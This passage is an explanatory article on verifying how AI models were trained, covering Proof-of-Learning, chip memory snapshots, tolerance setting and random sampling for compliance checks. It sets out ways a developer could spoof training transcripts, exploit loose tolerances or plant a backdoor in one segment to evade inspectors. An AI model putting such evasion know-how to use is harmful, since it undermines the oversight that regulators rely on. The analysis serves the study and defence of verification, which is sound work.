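# AI governance proposals that depend on unproven assumptions about how neural networks train

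## What training is, and what a Verifier tries to prove

AI governance covers the laws, international agreements and company policies that steer how people build and use AI systems. Many proposals concern training, the process that gives a neural network its abilities, because a rule about training can take effect before a dangerous model exists. Such a rule requires a way to check compliance. In the basic case, an inspector has a model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine what the model does, and the developer's account of how it produced them. The inspector must decide whether the developer used the data, order, settings and training time stated in that account.

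*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) lists some reasons a developer might lie about how it trained a model. It may have trained on forbidden material, such as examples of cyberattacks. It may have under-reported the length of training to appear to stay under a limit, or started from the weights of an earlier model that it never declared. It may also claim safety training that it skipped to save money. Testing the finished model settles few of these questions, partly because a developer can hide what a model is able to do.

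### How a training run works

Before training, the developer fills the weights with random numbers. The computer then repeats one short procedure, the training step, many thousands of times. It takes a batch, which is a small sample of the training data, and runs the model on it. It computes the loss, a number that measures how far the model's outputs fall from the correct ones. Next comes the gradient, which gives, for each weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight rose slightly. Finally the computer moves every weight a little way in the direction that lowers the loss. Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, write the update as

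Wᵢ = Wᵢ₋₁ − η ∇L(Wᵢ₋₁)

where Wᵢ stands for all the weights after step i, L for the average loss on the batch, ∇L for its gradient, and η for the learning rate, a setting that controls the size of the move. If a weight stands at 0.50, its gradient is 2 and the learning rate is 0.01, the step moves it to 0.48. Developers of large models mostly use elaborations of this rule that also keep running averages of past gradients.

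Each gradient depends on the weights from the previous step, so the same batches in a different order generally lead to different final weights. Developers control the order with a random seed, a short number fed into a pseudorandom generator. The same seed always yields the same random-looking choices, and it can fix both the initial weights and the shuffling of the data. Anyone who has the data, code, settings and seed can in principle repeat the run, though small rounding differences between machines usually keep the repeat from matching exactly.

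During the run, the developer saves checkpoints, which are copies of the weights partway through training. For example, in their main experiment, Choi and colleagues trained a version of GPT-2, a small language model with 124 million weights, for 18,000 steps and saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. Each batch held 491,520 tokens (words or fragments of words), for a total of about 8.8 billion. The record of a run is its training transcript, which *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) defines as the data in order, the settings and seed needed to reproduce the run, and the checkpoints. A spoofed transcript is a false one built to pass the inspector's checks.

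All this describes pretraining most directly. In that first stage, a language model learns to predict the next token of existing text, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual next token. The developer could list every document before training starts. In reinforcement learning, which developers now routinely add afterwards, the model generates its own attempts at a task, a scoring rule grades them, and the updates make high-scoring attempts more probable. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) observe in *zkLLMPoT* that common methods for this stage use a different objective without changing the network's own computation. But each new batch now depends on the current weights, so the developer cannot list the data in advance. This is a problem for one of the better defences against spoofing, which has the developer commit to its data before training starts.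 Shavit does not see an obvious way to extend that defence to reinforcement learning, and Choi and colleagues state that their protocol does not apply there.

### Prover and Verifier

Researchers borrow the terms "Prover" and "Verifier" from cryptography. The Prover trains a model and must show that it followed the rules, and the Verifier checks the Prover's account. Shavit considers two cases, a government overseeing companies within its borders and states checking one another under an agreement. In both, Shavit treats the Prover as a "covert adversary", one that would gain from breaking the rules but will do so only if it can still appear compliant. A scheme can therefore work without making cheating impossible, if the chance of getting caught is high enough to deter it.

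This Prover is harder to guard against than the one researchers first considered. Jia and colleagues designed their checks largely against a thief who has someone else's finished model and wants to claim authorship without paying for the training. That thief gains nothing if the deception costs as much as the original run. A developer hiding a violation already knows the true training history, and Shavit allows that it might pay double the cost of training to avoid being caught.

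The Verifier can mistakenly accept a spoofed transcript (false acceptance) or reject an honest one (false accusation). Choi and colleagues' definition of a valid protocol limits both errors. The Verifier must accept a true transcript with probability at least 1 − δ₁. It must reject with probability at least 1 − δ₂ any spoof that a computationally feasible adversary can produce. Both δ₁ and δ₂ must be far below one half.

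These two numbers require very different evidence. A Verifier can estimate δ₁ by training honestly many times and counting the false alarms. Counting doesn't work for δ₂ because its definition covers every feasible way of cheating, including those nobody has thought of yet, so catching all the known attacks is encouraging but does not bound δ₂.

The Verifier also has to trade one error against the other. An honest repeat does not match exactly, so the Verifier has to tolerate some difference, but a looser tolerance makes cheating easier to hide and a tighter one fails more honest developers. Small error rates also add up over a run. If each of the 18 segments between checkpoints in the GPT-2 run had an independent 1 percent chance of failing by accident, an honest developer would face at least one false alarm in about one run out of six. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You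 Think* (Fang, Jia and colleagues, 2022), written by a team that includes all the original designers of the method, concluded that nobody can yet set the tolerance optimally because there is no precise model of how the noise affects training.

### Why the Verifier does not simply repeat the run

The obvious check, repeating all the training and comparing the results, is unworkable as a routine. Choi and colleagues point out that a government doing this would have to spend as much on computing as every AI developer combined. Shavit adds that developers would refuse to hand over their data, weights and settings, and that the repeated run would diverge from the original anyway.

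Even if the Verifier can afford to repeat the training, a match would show only that the transcript leads to these weights. The developer might still have reached them by another route. In Shavit's trivial example, a Prover presents trained weights as the random starting point and claims that no training has happened yet. Some rule has to exclude such false accounts before repeating the training can show how the weights were actually produced.

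A practical check must use far less compute than the training did, which limits what it can detect. Choi and colleagues accept that an efficient Verifier will almost certainly miss a transcript that misreports only a few data points, so they aim to catch transcripts that misreport a substantial fraction of the data.

In principle, a cryptographic method called a zero-knowledge proof can convince the Verifier that a computation followed the declared procedure, without the Verifier having to repeat it or see the data or weights. This has been too slow for large models because the proof must account for every intermediate value of every step, in a form of integer arithmetic that AI chips do not handle well. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) gives a proving time of two to four minutes for one step of a light kind of fine-tuning on models of 3 to 13 billion weights, about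 a thousand times as long as the step itself.

Liang and colleagues avoid that burden by proving how a model performs instead. The developer first locks in a set of weights, the auditor then picks test sequences, and the developer proves the weights' results on them. This is useful for a rule about what a model can do, but it doesn't prove how the weights were produced.

For questions about history, researchers turned to checks that rely on observed regularities in training. According to Fang and colleagues, Proof-of-Learning gave up rigorous guarantees in order to scale. *OVIG* (2026), a scheme for outsourced training, still relies on such regularities. A committee replays randomly chosen stretches of a run and judges the result against an "empirical boundary" that the model's owner sets beforehand.

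### Empirical assumptions and how they become quiet

An empirical assumption about training is a claim about how neural networks behave during training that a proposal needs to be true, but that is supported by observation rather than proof. One example is that two honest repeats of the same thousand training steps end close together. Experiments can support this claim for the models, data and settings tested, but they leave open whether it holds for a model a thousand times larger, or when a capable opponent is trying to break it. Cryptography also depends on unproved conjectures, but those are exact mathematical statements that do not change when developers change their training recipe. The assumptions behind Proof-of-Learning are less settled. Fang and colleagues showed that proving them amounts to solving open problems in learning theory.

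Such an assumption is quiet when a reader could adopt the proposal without noticing it. Usually nobody has concealed anything.

Some papers state the unproven assumption only in an appendix or a limitations section. Choi and colleagues make the Prover derive its initial weights and data order from its dataset, so that it cannot choose a convenient starting point. They suggest in the main text that it may be extremely hard to find a permitted starting point that trains to a chosen end point. Their argument for this is in an appendix, where they write that it depends on a "sometimes-invalid assumption" about how far apart the possible end points of training lie. They give a counterexample, a network that ends with every weight at zero wherever it starts, and leave fixing the argument to future work. The appendix is candid about the problem, but someone who reads only the abstract learns that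 the procedures catch "a wide variety of attacks".

Shavit's framework calls for a "Proof-of-Training-Transcript" protocol, whose definition requires that no method of forging transcripts succeed within a given budget of computing time, except with small probability. This can hide an assumption, because anyone who writes that the Verifier "runs the protocol" has already assumed that transcripts are hard to forge. Shavit leaves finding a protocol that meets the definition as an open problem.

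Legal definitions can also depend on assumptions about training. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" once its training takes more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), this presumption requires that somebody can reliably measure or report the total, and that the threshold separates riskier systems from safer ones and will continue to do so.

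Policy reports also leave out caveats when they cite technical tools. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists the provenance of training data among the things that can be verified "today or in the near future". The brief cites Choi and colleagues' paper in a note on hardware mechanisms but omits the paper's warnings that its methods are not provably robust, do not cover reinforcement learning, and require the Prover to disclose its data, weights and code. A six-page brief has no room for every qualification, and the Board does report that experts disagree about whether hardware-based checks between states are feasible at all. Still, a diplomat who relied on that list would think the problem closer to solved than the researchers do.

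*Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023), an earlier proposal for a public trust that would license training data, adopts Proof-of-Learning. It leaves the unsolved part, designing a process that catches spoofs, to the trust.

Other policy writers have kept the caveats. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) repeats those about reinforcement learning and confidentiality. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists detecting data and code built to fool partial re-runs as an unsolved research challenge.

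Seven proposals depend on unproven assumptions about how neural networks train. The first four are methods for checking a training history, and the other three are rules or safety measures that rely on what training does to a model.

1. In Proof-of-Learning, Jia and colleagues have the Verifier re-run selected stretches of a logged run, which works if honest repeats land close together and forging a log costs at least as much as training.
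2. Shavit would have AI chips occasionally record a fingerprint of the weights in their memory, and would make the Prover explain each one with a transcript, on the conjecture that nobody can feasibly find a second valid history for the same weights.
3. Choi and colleagues test whether each checkpoint fits the data from the steps just before it unusually well, as it should if models briefly memorise recent data.
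4. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) sets out to remove the differences between machines, so that an auditor who repeats the training can expect exactly the same result.
5. Compute thresholds, such as the one in the EU AI Act, attach legal duties to the amount of computation used in training, on the premise that this amount tracks capability.
6. Data filtering removes dangerous material before training, in the expectation that the model will then lack the corresponding knowledge and will not easily regain it.
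7. Reasoning monitoring has people or software read the steps that a model writes out before it answers, and depends on training that leaves those steps informative about what the model is doing.

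## Checking a training run by re-running parts of it

In Proof-of-Learning, the first of the seven proposals, the Verifier repeats short stretches of a training run and compares the results with the checkpoints that the Prover saved. Jia and colleagues intended it for disputes over who trained a model, and also for customers who pay a contractor to train one and want evidence that the contractor did the work. The Prover only has to keep better records, without changing its model or its training method.

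### The procedure

During training, the Prover records which data went into each batch, the settings in use, and a hash of the data, which is a short digital fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the data. Every k steps, the Prover also saves a checkpoint. It then encrypts the whole record so that only the Verifier can read it, signs it, and publishes it with a timestamp. The data can stay private until the Verifier asks for particular batches, because the Verifier would detect a substitution by checking the data against the published hashes.

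The Verifier first checks the initial weights. If the Prover claims a random start, the Verifier runs a statistical test on each layer to see whether its weights look like draws from the declared distribution. In experiments by Jia and colleagues on two image-recognition networks, the test detected training after an average of seven steps in ResNet-20 and one step in the larger ResNet-50. If the Prover started from an existing model, it must supply a transcript for that model too, and so on back to a random start.

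Next the Verifier picks some segments between neighbouring checkpoints. For each one it loads the earlier checkpoint, runs the k steps with the recorded batches and settings, and measures the reproduction error:

ε = ‖W′ₜ₊ₖ − Wₜ₊ₖ‖

Here Wₜ₊ₖ is the Prover's later checkpoint, W′ₜ₊ₖ is the Verifier's recomputed version, and the bars stand for a distance, usually the straight-line distance over all the weights. The Verifier accepts the transcript if ε stays within a tolerance δ for every segment it checks, and rejects it otherwise.

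Each check starts from one of the Prover's checkpoints, so that small differences between machines have little time to build up. Jia and colleagues measured this effect by training ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. They scaled the error so that 1 is the distance between two models trained independently from different random starts. Repeating one step gave an error of about 0.001. Repeating the whole run of 78,000 steps, with the same initial weights, data order and settings, gave about 0.96, so the honest repeat ended almost as far from the original as an unrelated model would. With one checkpoint per pass through the data (390 steps), which many developers save anyway, the error stayed well below 1.

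### Setting the tolerance

Jia and colleagues set the tolerance above the largest error that honest repeats produce and below the distance between two independently trained models. Suppose honest repeats of a segment on various chips give errors between 0.002 and 0.006. A tolerance of 0.004 would reject some honest developers. A tolerance of 0.05 would accept them all, but also any false checkpoint within 0.05 of the Verifier's result.

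They suggest the average size of a few training updates as a rule of thumb, and say the law could prescribe an acceptable range. But they acknowledge that the right value depends on the hardware, the network's design, the data, the spacing of checkpoints and the training settings, so a single number set by law would fit few runs.

The spacing matters because longer segments accumulate more error even when the trainer is honest, and so need a looser tolerance. *OVIG* tested how many of 100 targeted predictions a dishonest trainer could change while staying within a distance tolerance calibrated on honest repeats. On Qwen3-4B, a language model with 4 billion weights, the trainer could change none with segments of one step, 13 with 100 steps, and all of them with 2,000 steps. On an image-recognition network, the trainer could change 60 predictions with segments of just one step. Fang and colleagues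 therefore insist that the Verifier, and never the Prover, should choose the spacing.

Calibration can also go wrong when the Verifier does it carefully. In *SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026), the Verifier trains its own model by the declared recipe, repeats segments of that run, and sets the tolerance at ten times the largest error it finds. Each error is a fraction of the distance the weights moved during the segment. For a small image classifier, the tolerance ranged from 0.05 to 0.84 across calibration runs. At 0.84, a checkpoint could be off by most of the distance the weights moved and still pass.

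The check let a false segment through in one partly fabricated run. The Verifier happened to pick the segment where the real training had stopped, after 35 of the segment's 50 steps. The segment passed because its error was 0.58, within that Verifier's tolerance of 0.65. The same check also rejected about 3 percent of the honest runs of this classifier, a network with no more than half a million weights.

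The calibration also required a lot of computation. Checking a submission took under 1.5 seconds of re-running, but the Verifier's own reference run brought the total computation to between 1.5 and 2.3 times that of training the model again. A Verifier could use the same reference run for many submissions only if they shared a recipe.

### Reproducibility and representativeness

Fang and colleagues identified two assumptions behind this procedure. They call the first reproducibility. Take an honest run that passes through the weights W₁, W₂, …, W_T, and let Ŵₜ₊₁ be the Verifier's result when it repeats step t from Wₜ with the same data and settings. Reproducibility holds if there is a bound δ, much smaller than 1, such that

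‖Wₜ₊₁ − Ŵₜ₊₁‖ ≤ δ for every step t.

The errors in any finite run have some bound, since one of them must be the largest. The Verifier's difficulty is knowing a small enough bound before it judges the transcript.

Fang and colleagues proved that a best tolerance exists. Suppose the Verifier wants to accept 99 percent of honest repeats of a given step, and accepts any result within a set distance of the average honest result. At a distance of zero it accepts essentially none of the honest repeats, and as the distance grows it eventually accepts nearly all of them. If the noise varies continuously, the share accepted rises without jumps, so there is a smallest distance at which it reaches 99 percent, and this is the tightest tolerance the Verifier can use.

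The proof doesn't give the radius. Calculating it would require a precise model of the noise at that point in training on the Prover's own hardware and software, and nobody has such a model yet. Jia and colleagues assumed that the noise follows the same distribution at every step, which would justify one fixed tolerance. Fang and colleagues consider that assumption an oversimplification.

They also proved a companion result for false steps. Given a distribution of the false steps that a cheating Prover might submit, there is a largest tolerance that accepts no more than, say, 1 percent of them. If honest developers need a larger tolerance than this, no setting can satisfy both requirements. The Verifier cannot easily tell whether this is the case, because the distribution depends on what cheaters come up with.

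The other assumption, representativeness, concerns checking only part of the run. Fang and colleagues call a subset of steps representative if it contains at least one invalid step whenever the full run does. Checking such a subset is as good as checking every step. Proof-of-Learning saves effort only if the Verifier can find a representative subset smaller than the full run.

Jia and colleagues had the Verifier check the largest updates in each pass through the data. They reasoned that honest updates tend to be small, while a forger who takes shortcuts would probably produce conspicuously large ones. If each pass has 390 steps, with a checkpoint every 10 steps, a Verifier that checks five segments per pass repeats only 50 steps, or about 13 percent of the training.

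Fang and colleagues object that this rule considers the size of each update in isolation. Checking one step can provide evidence that another is valid only if the choice of steps accounts for how they depend on each other, and nobody knows how to do this for neural networks. With a fixed rule, the Prover also knows in advance what kind of segment the Verifier will inspect.

Published attacks defeated the original scheme by breaking these two assumptions. Because nobody can yet prove them, Fang and colleagues recommended relying more on cryptography, for example by making the Prover commit to its data before the Verifier asks any questions. Even then, a perfect re-run would not settle whether someone could find a second valid history for the same weights with little compute.

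### Choosing segments at random

Random choice removes the Prover's advance knowledge. If a fraction x of the segments is false, each random pick misses them with probability 1 − x, and n independent picks all miss with probability (1 − x)ⁿ. The chance of catching at least one false segment is therefore

1 − (1 − x)ⁿ.

If 1 percent of the segments are false and the Verifier checks 100, it has a 63 percent chance of finding at least one false segment, since 0.99¹⁰⁰ is about 0.37. The table gives the chance for other cases.

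| Share of segments that are false | 10 checked | 29 checked | 100 checked | 300 checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | 95% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 10% | 25% | 63% | 95% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 3% | 10% | 26% |

The formula does not include the length of the run. Checking 300 segments means repeating 3 percent of a run with 10,000 segments, but only 0.3 percent of a run with 100,000. Random checking therefore repeats a smaller share of a longer run, provided that the violation takes up the same share of both runs.

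Many violations would affect too few segments for a random sample to catch reliably. If one segment in 10,000 is false, a Verifier that checks 100 at random has a 1 percent chance of checking the false one. In the experiments of Nguyen and colleagues, the chance of catching one false segment was between 1.5 and 12 percent. Their example is a Prover who tampers with one segment to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a chosen input triggers.

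Randomly choosing which parts of the run to repeat gives the Verifier a calculable chance of catching violations of a given size. This is a weaker guarantee than knowing that those parts represent the whole run, which random choice does not ensure.

Nguyen and colleagues tested the formula on fabricated runs, checking 10 segments of each. When a tenth of the run is fabricated, the formula predicts that at most 35 percent of runs will pass. Between 31 and 49 percent did, depending on the type of network. The excess arose almost entirely because the randomly drawn segments happened to miss the fabricated ones more often than expected. With 30 percent fabricated, between 2 and 4 percent of runs passed, and with half fabricated, none did. The team tried only one way of fabricating a run, and it was not designed to fool the re-running itself.

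The formula also depends on how the Verifier organises the check. The Prover must publish hashes of all its checkpoints before it learns which segments the Verifier will open. Nguyen and colleagues point out that revealing the picks gradually during training would tell the Prover when the checking was over. Each segment must also start from the weights where the previous one ended, and the last must end in the model that the Prover delivers. Otherwise a Prover could show segments from an honest run and deliver a model from a different one. *OVIG* builds this requirement into its protocol.

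The formula is correct only if a false segment always fails when the Verifier checks it. A loose tolerance can let some false segments pass. If a false segment fails only with probability c, the chance of detection falls to 1 − (1 − cx)ⁿ. When c is one half, the 63 percent in the earlier example becomes 39 percent.

### Better tolerances

One reply to the problem of fixed tolerances is to let the tolerance vary with the step. Fang and colleagues propose comparing the update that the Prover claims, g, with the update that the Verifier gets, g′, and accepting the step only if

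‖g − g′‖ < α · min(‖g‖, ‖g′‖).

The tolerance then grows with the size of the update. The rule also limits differences in direction. With α = 1, the gap between the two updates must be shorter than either of them. In a triangle, the angle opposite the shortest side is at most 60 degrees, so the directions of the two updates can differ by no more than that. In their experiments, this rule stopped all the attacks known at the time, including their own. They could not show that it is optimal, and the right α still depends on the machines and software.

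*OVIG* uses a more detailed comparison. At the end of a segment, the Verifier computes the gradient twice on the same batch, once at the Prover's checkpoint and once at its own result. It then compares the spread of differences across individual weights, from smallest to largest, with the spread from honest repeats on ten types of GPU (the chips that do most AI training). This is more likely than a single overall distance to reveal a large change to a few weights. In the test with targeted predictions, no manipulation that stayed within the boundary set by the honest repeats succeeded, even with segments of 2,000 steps.

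After calibration on the first 100 steps, the boundary rejected at most 0.43 percent of the next 3,000 honest steps. But if segments failed independently at that rate, a Verifier that checked 100 of them would wrongly reject about 35 percent of honest developers.

For actual use, *OVIG* makes the boundary three times as wide. This wider boundary rejected no honest segments in the paper's main attack tests, but when calibrated on mathematics problems, it rejected 1.1 percent of honest segments from training on general instructions. At that rate, running 100 independent checks on each developer would wrongly reject about two out of three honest developers, or fewer if the failures cluster in a few unusual runs.

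*OVIG* also uses one boundary for the whole run, calibrated early, when honest re-runs differ most, so the boundary is probably looser than necessary later. Most of its language-model tests involved fine-tuning about 25 million weights, and one involved about a billion. *OVIG* lists as a limitation that a boundary may stop being valid after substantial changes to the model, training method, software or hardware. Developers of frontier models change all of these regularly.

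### Making cheating unprofitable

Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2024) propose a more modest scheme in *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security*. It only has to make honest training more profitable than cheating for a Prover who cares about money, so it can miss some false transcripts. They designed it for blockchains, where participants would earn rewards for training models instead of solving useless puzzles.

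The Prover publishes a hash of its weights after each segment, and the Verifier picks n segments at random and repeats them. The scheme dictates the random seed, so the Prover cannot choose the order of the data, and the Verifier expects to get exactly the same weights. This removes the tolerance that attackers had exploited, but only if someone can remove the noise between machines. Zhao and colleagues mention the issue in a footnote and suggest using high numerical precision and a very small tolerance.

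Suppose that honest training costs M, the reward is R, and a Prover trains only a fraction ρ of the segments honestly. If nobody else is competing for the reward and there is no fine, its expected profit is roughly

ρⁿR − ρM.

Suppose the full training run costs the Prover M = 100, and the Prover receives R = 200 if it passes the checks. An honest Prover earns 100. A Prover that skips a tenth of the work saves 10, but a single random check gives it a 10 percent chance of losing the 200. Its expected profit is 0.9 × 200 − 90 = 90, which is less than the honest Prover earns. With ten checks, it would lose about 20 on average.

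Competition makes cheating harder to deter, because a Prover that skips work may finish first and claim the reward. Zhao and colleagues proved that without any fine, the number of checks needs to grow only logarithmically with the number of segments, as long as the advantage of finishing early is limited. For a run of 1,000 segments with the costs above and no competition, their formula gives 16 checks. If the Prover also pays a fine comparable to the reward, a constant number of checks is enough for a run of any length.

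If the scheme works, nobody cheats, and a Verifier that is paid for its verdict can save money by approving everything without checking it. Once Verifiers do this, cheating becomes worthwhile again. Zhao and colleagues call this the Verifier's Dilemma. They proved that honest behaviour on both sides cannot be a stable outcome if checking is costly and Verifiers report only "success" or "fail".

In their solution, the Prover trains some segments with a different permitted seed, and Verifiers earn a bonus for finding these harmless "flags". This makes each check less likely to expose cheating, because a Prover can pass off a false segment as a flag and hope that Verifiers misidentify it. With five honest Verifiers, the estimated chance that a check exposes cheating is one half. A government inspectorate has its own reasons to find violations, but it could still become careless after years of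 clean results. Planting flags would be one way to test it.

The scheme was tested on two small image-recognition tasks, with each training run split into 1,000 segments. Checking 50 segments exposed almost all the partly false runs and took each Verifier 6.1 percent of the training time. The scheme uses five Verifiers, so checking takes about 30 percent of the training time in total.

The scheme's main weakness for AI governance is that Zhao and colleagues assume a cheating Prover gains only the computing cost it avoids. They leave the case of a Prover that benefits from a wrongly trained model largely to future work, but that is the case a regulator usually faces.

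*OVIG* includes this benefit in its formula for the deposit that a cheating Prover forfeits. If cheating saves no computing and the Prover receives no reward for passing, the penalty L has to satisfy

L > (1 − p)V / (p − η)

where V is the value of the hidden violation, p the chance of catching it, and η the chance of wrongly rejecting an honest Prover. Take a violation worth $1 billion and a false-rejection rate of 0.5 percent. If 1 percent of the segments are false and the Verifier checks 100, p is 63 percent and a penalty of about $580 million is enough. If only one segment in 10,000 is false, p drops to 1 percent and the penalty has to be about $200 billion, which few companies could pay. And when p is lower than η, no penalty works, because raising it would cost honest developers more than dishonest ones.

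## Tracing a chip's memory snapshot to a single training history

Re-running parts of a training run can expose a false transcript, but a developer may hide a run by not submitting a transcript at all. Shavit's 2023 framework, the second of the seven proposals, addresses this by checking the chips themselves. The largest training runs use thousands of specialised AI chips for weeks or months. If each chip occasionally records the weights in its memory, an inspector can later examine a sample of chips and ask the Prover to account for every record.

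The framework depends on trajectory uniqueness, the conjecture that nobody can feasibly find a second valid training history that ends in the same weights. A Prover that found one could give the inspector a false account that passes every re-run.

### From the chip to the transcript

A large model does not fit in one chip's memory, so developers split its weights into shards of millions or billions of numbers and place one on each chip. Training updates every shard at every step. In Shavit's design, the chip's firmware (its built-in control software) pauses the computation at random moments, copies the shard to the Prover's storage, and computes a hash of it. The chip stores the hash in memory that only the firmware can write to, or signs it and sends it to a server that the Verifier trusts. The timing must be random because a Prover that knew the schedule could load harmless weights just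 before each snapshot.

The hash keeps the weights secret, but when the Verifier later asks for the shard that produced it, only the original will match. The Prover must also supply a training transcript that leads to that shard. The two sides can run the checks on a neutral computing cluster with no outside connection, which reports only whether the transcript passed.

The Verifier catches a violation only if every link in this chain holds:

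1. The Verifier knows which chips the Prover owns. In 2023, fewer than two dozen factories worldwide could make chips of the necessary kind, so governments could register each chip where it is made and track its sales.
2. The chips log their snapshots honestly. Inspectors check each chip's serial number, read its log, and look for signs of physical tampering.
3. Inspectors open at least one chip that took part in the forbidden run and logged a snapshot of it.
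4. The Verifier rejects any false transcript that the Prover offers for that snapshot.
5. The Verifier can tell from a true transcript that the run broke the rules.

Registering, securing and sampling chips are engineering and logistics problems, but whether the Verifier can reject false transcripts depends on how neural networks train.

The scheme also places a heavy burden on honest developers. Inspectors cannot tell from a single shard how large its training run was, so the Prover needs a transcript for every snapshot they find, including those from small experiments. AI chips also do other work, such as climate modelling, which the firmware cannot easily distinguish from training. Until someone solves this problem, Shavit would exempt some chips, and the guarantee would not cover them.

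### How many chips to inspect

Let H be the number of operations in the run that the Verifier wants to catch, a the number that one chip performs in a day, and C the number of chips the Prover owns. To finish in T days, the Prover needs at least H/(aT) chips, so a randomly drawn chip took part with probability H/(aTC). If a chip takes f snapshots a day on average, the chance that it has at least one from the run is 1 − e^(−fT). The chance that an inspected chip carries evidence is therefore

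q = H/(aTC) × (1 − e^(−fT)).

If inspectors draw a new sample every T days, the number of chips they need for a detection probability p is

s = ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − q).

This is the formula for randomly chosen training segments again, solved for the size of the sample.

One of Shavit's examples is a projected run of 9.9 × 10²⁴ operations. An Nvidia H100 chip can perform at most about 8.64 × 10¹⁹ operations a day, so the run takes about 115,000 chip-days. Finishing it in 30 days requires at least 3,800 chips, or 3.8 percent of the stock of a Prover with 100,000 chips. At 0.1 snapshots a day, a chip has a 95 percent chance of logging at least one in 30 days. Each inspection therefore has a 3.6 percent chance of finding evidence, and a 90 percent chance of catching the run requires about 62 inspections a month. Shavit's table lists nearly the same number, 771 a year.

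Larger runs are much easier to catch because they occupy more chips. For the same Prover, catching a run the size of GPT-3's (3.14 × 10²³ operations) would require about 24,300 inspections a year, while catching one of 1.27 × 10²⁶ operations would require only 60. Shavit also estimated the staff needed to detect runs of about 10²⁵ operations among 10 million chips worldwide, each three times as fast as an H100. About 232 inspectors would be enough if each checked 1,000 chips a year. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, had 280 inspectors in 2021.

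A Prover gains little by changing how many chips it uses for a training run. If it uses fewer chips for longer, inspectors are less likely to sample one of them each month but have more months to do it. Shavit calculates that this lowers the chance of detection by less than 5 percent. Using more chips for a shorter time doesn't help, because the total number of snapshots stays the same.

A snapshot is evidence against the Prover only if the run had already passed H operations when the chip saved it. Shavit therefore guarantees the stated chance of detection only for runs of at least 2H operations, and suggests that the Verifier set H at half the size of the smallest run it wants to catch.

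### The step that nobody has proved

The sampling formula counts a run as caught once an inspector opens a chip with an incriminating snapshot. This is correct only if the Verifier then rejects every false transcript. If it rejects only half of them, the 90 percent chance of detection falls to 45 percent. Opening every chip would raise it only to 50 percent, because one false transcript can cover all the snapshots from a run. Shavit allows for this in an appendix by subtracting the chance of accepting a false transcript from the Verifier's final confidence.

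Assuming a fixed rejection rate may also be too optimistic. The Prover can't influence which chips inspectors draw at random, but if it found a reliable way to forge transcripts, it could use it every time, and the chance of detection would fall close to zero. Shavit sees one advantage for the Verifier, since the Prover must submit its transcript without knowing all the tests. The Verifier could keep some of them secret, as the nuclear inspectors do.

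Re-running can catch a transcript whose steps do not lead to the recorded weights, within the limits of tolerances and sampling. The framework relies solely on the uniqueness conjecture to guard against a second history that does lead to them. Shavit writes that it is "plausible that it would be very difficult" to find such a history.

The main reason given is the enormous number of values a shard could take. Even with each weight rounded to a single bit, there are far more than 2 to the power of a million possibilities, so two different runs will not produce the same shard by chance. The argument is weaker against a Prover that knows which weights it has to reach and can work towards them.

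The snapshot records only one shard of the network, so the Prover could invent the rest. Shavit thinks this would probably not make forgery easier, because the invented layers would need a valid training history of their own and would have to pass exactly the right signals to the recorded shard at every step.

If different training histories can produce the same weights, the Verifier can no longer enforce rules about a model's history, such as its training data, settings or amount of training. Rules about what the finished model can do are less affected, because the same weights will score the same on any test, whichever history produced them.

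The Proof-of-Training-Transcript protocol that Shavit calls for must withstand any forger with less than F computing time, even one that starts from the true transcript, and must let the Verifier finish its check within time J. A transcript counts as forged if it adds or removes at least a set number of data points or changes the settings by at least a set amount. A useful protocol would have a small J and an F well above the computing time of the original training.

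### Deriving the seed from the data

Choi and colleagues try to make uniqueness more likely by restricting which training histories count as valid. Without restrictions, a Prover could start from weights close to the ones it wants to reach and claim they were random, since statistical tests of randomness are too loose to detect this. It could also design or reorder the training data so that each update moves the weights towards the target.

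Their protocol removes both freedoms by computing the random seed from the dataset:

s = H(H(d₁) ∘ H(d₂) ∘ … ∘ H(dₐ) ∘ s_rand)

Here H is a hash function (above, it was the number of operations), d₁ to dₐ are the data points, and ∘ joins strings end to end. The Prover picks s_rand, a 32-bit number, so that it can repeat an experiment with different seeds. Public pseudorandom generators then turn s into the initial weights and the order of the data. The Verifier can recompute all of this from the hashes of the data points.

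Suppose a Prover trained on a million documents, 10,000 of them forbidden, and wants to present a history without the forbidden ones. Removing them changes the seed, so training on the smaller dataset would begin from unrelated weights and use the documents in an unrelated order. Each edit the Prover made to the remaining documents to steer training back towards the weights in the snapshot would change the seed again. To design a batch for a particular moment in training, the Prover would have to know the weights at that moment, and it cannot know them until it has fixed all the data.

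Choi and colleagues conclude that the declared dataset is then the only one anybody can efficiently find that would produce the same checkpoints through honest training. This conclusion depends on a second empirical assumption, because the Verifier must confirm that the run followed the declared order, and the statistical test for this relies on the model's memorization of recent data. The test also shows only whether the Prover used each data point in the right segment, and a segment in their GPT-2 experiment lasted 1,000 steps. They also treat the hash function as a perfect source of randomness, which no real function is, and leave a sounder cryptographic basis to future work.

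Baker and colleagues also discuss a possible way around the protocol, though nobody knows how to carry it out. A forger would use synthetic data that pushes the weights in a chosen direction from almost any starting values, and so would not need to know the weights in advance. They suggest detecting such data by checking whether a run's gradients are too similar to one another.

The protocol requires the Prover to have its data before training starts. If the data arrive in large portions instead, Choi and colleagues' method can derive a new seed for each portion. The portions must be large because a Prover could try every possible order of a small one, such as the 120 orders of five data points.

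The protocol does not cover reinforcement learning, because the training data do not exist in advance. Baker and colleagues think the Verifier might instead check how the Prover generated the data, to rule out methods that would help a forger, but this is so far only a suggestion for research.

### The permutation argument

Even with the seed tied to the data, a Prover could try seed after seed, hoping that a permitted starting point happens to train to the target. Choi and colleagues argue informally, from four premises, that this would take far too many attempts.

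The first is that many different sets of weights describe the same network. Consider a network with one input x and two hidden units, which are intermediate values that the network computes on the way to its output:

output = 3σ(2x) + 7σ(5x)

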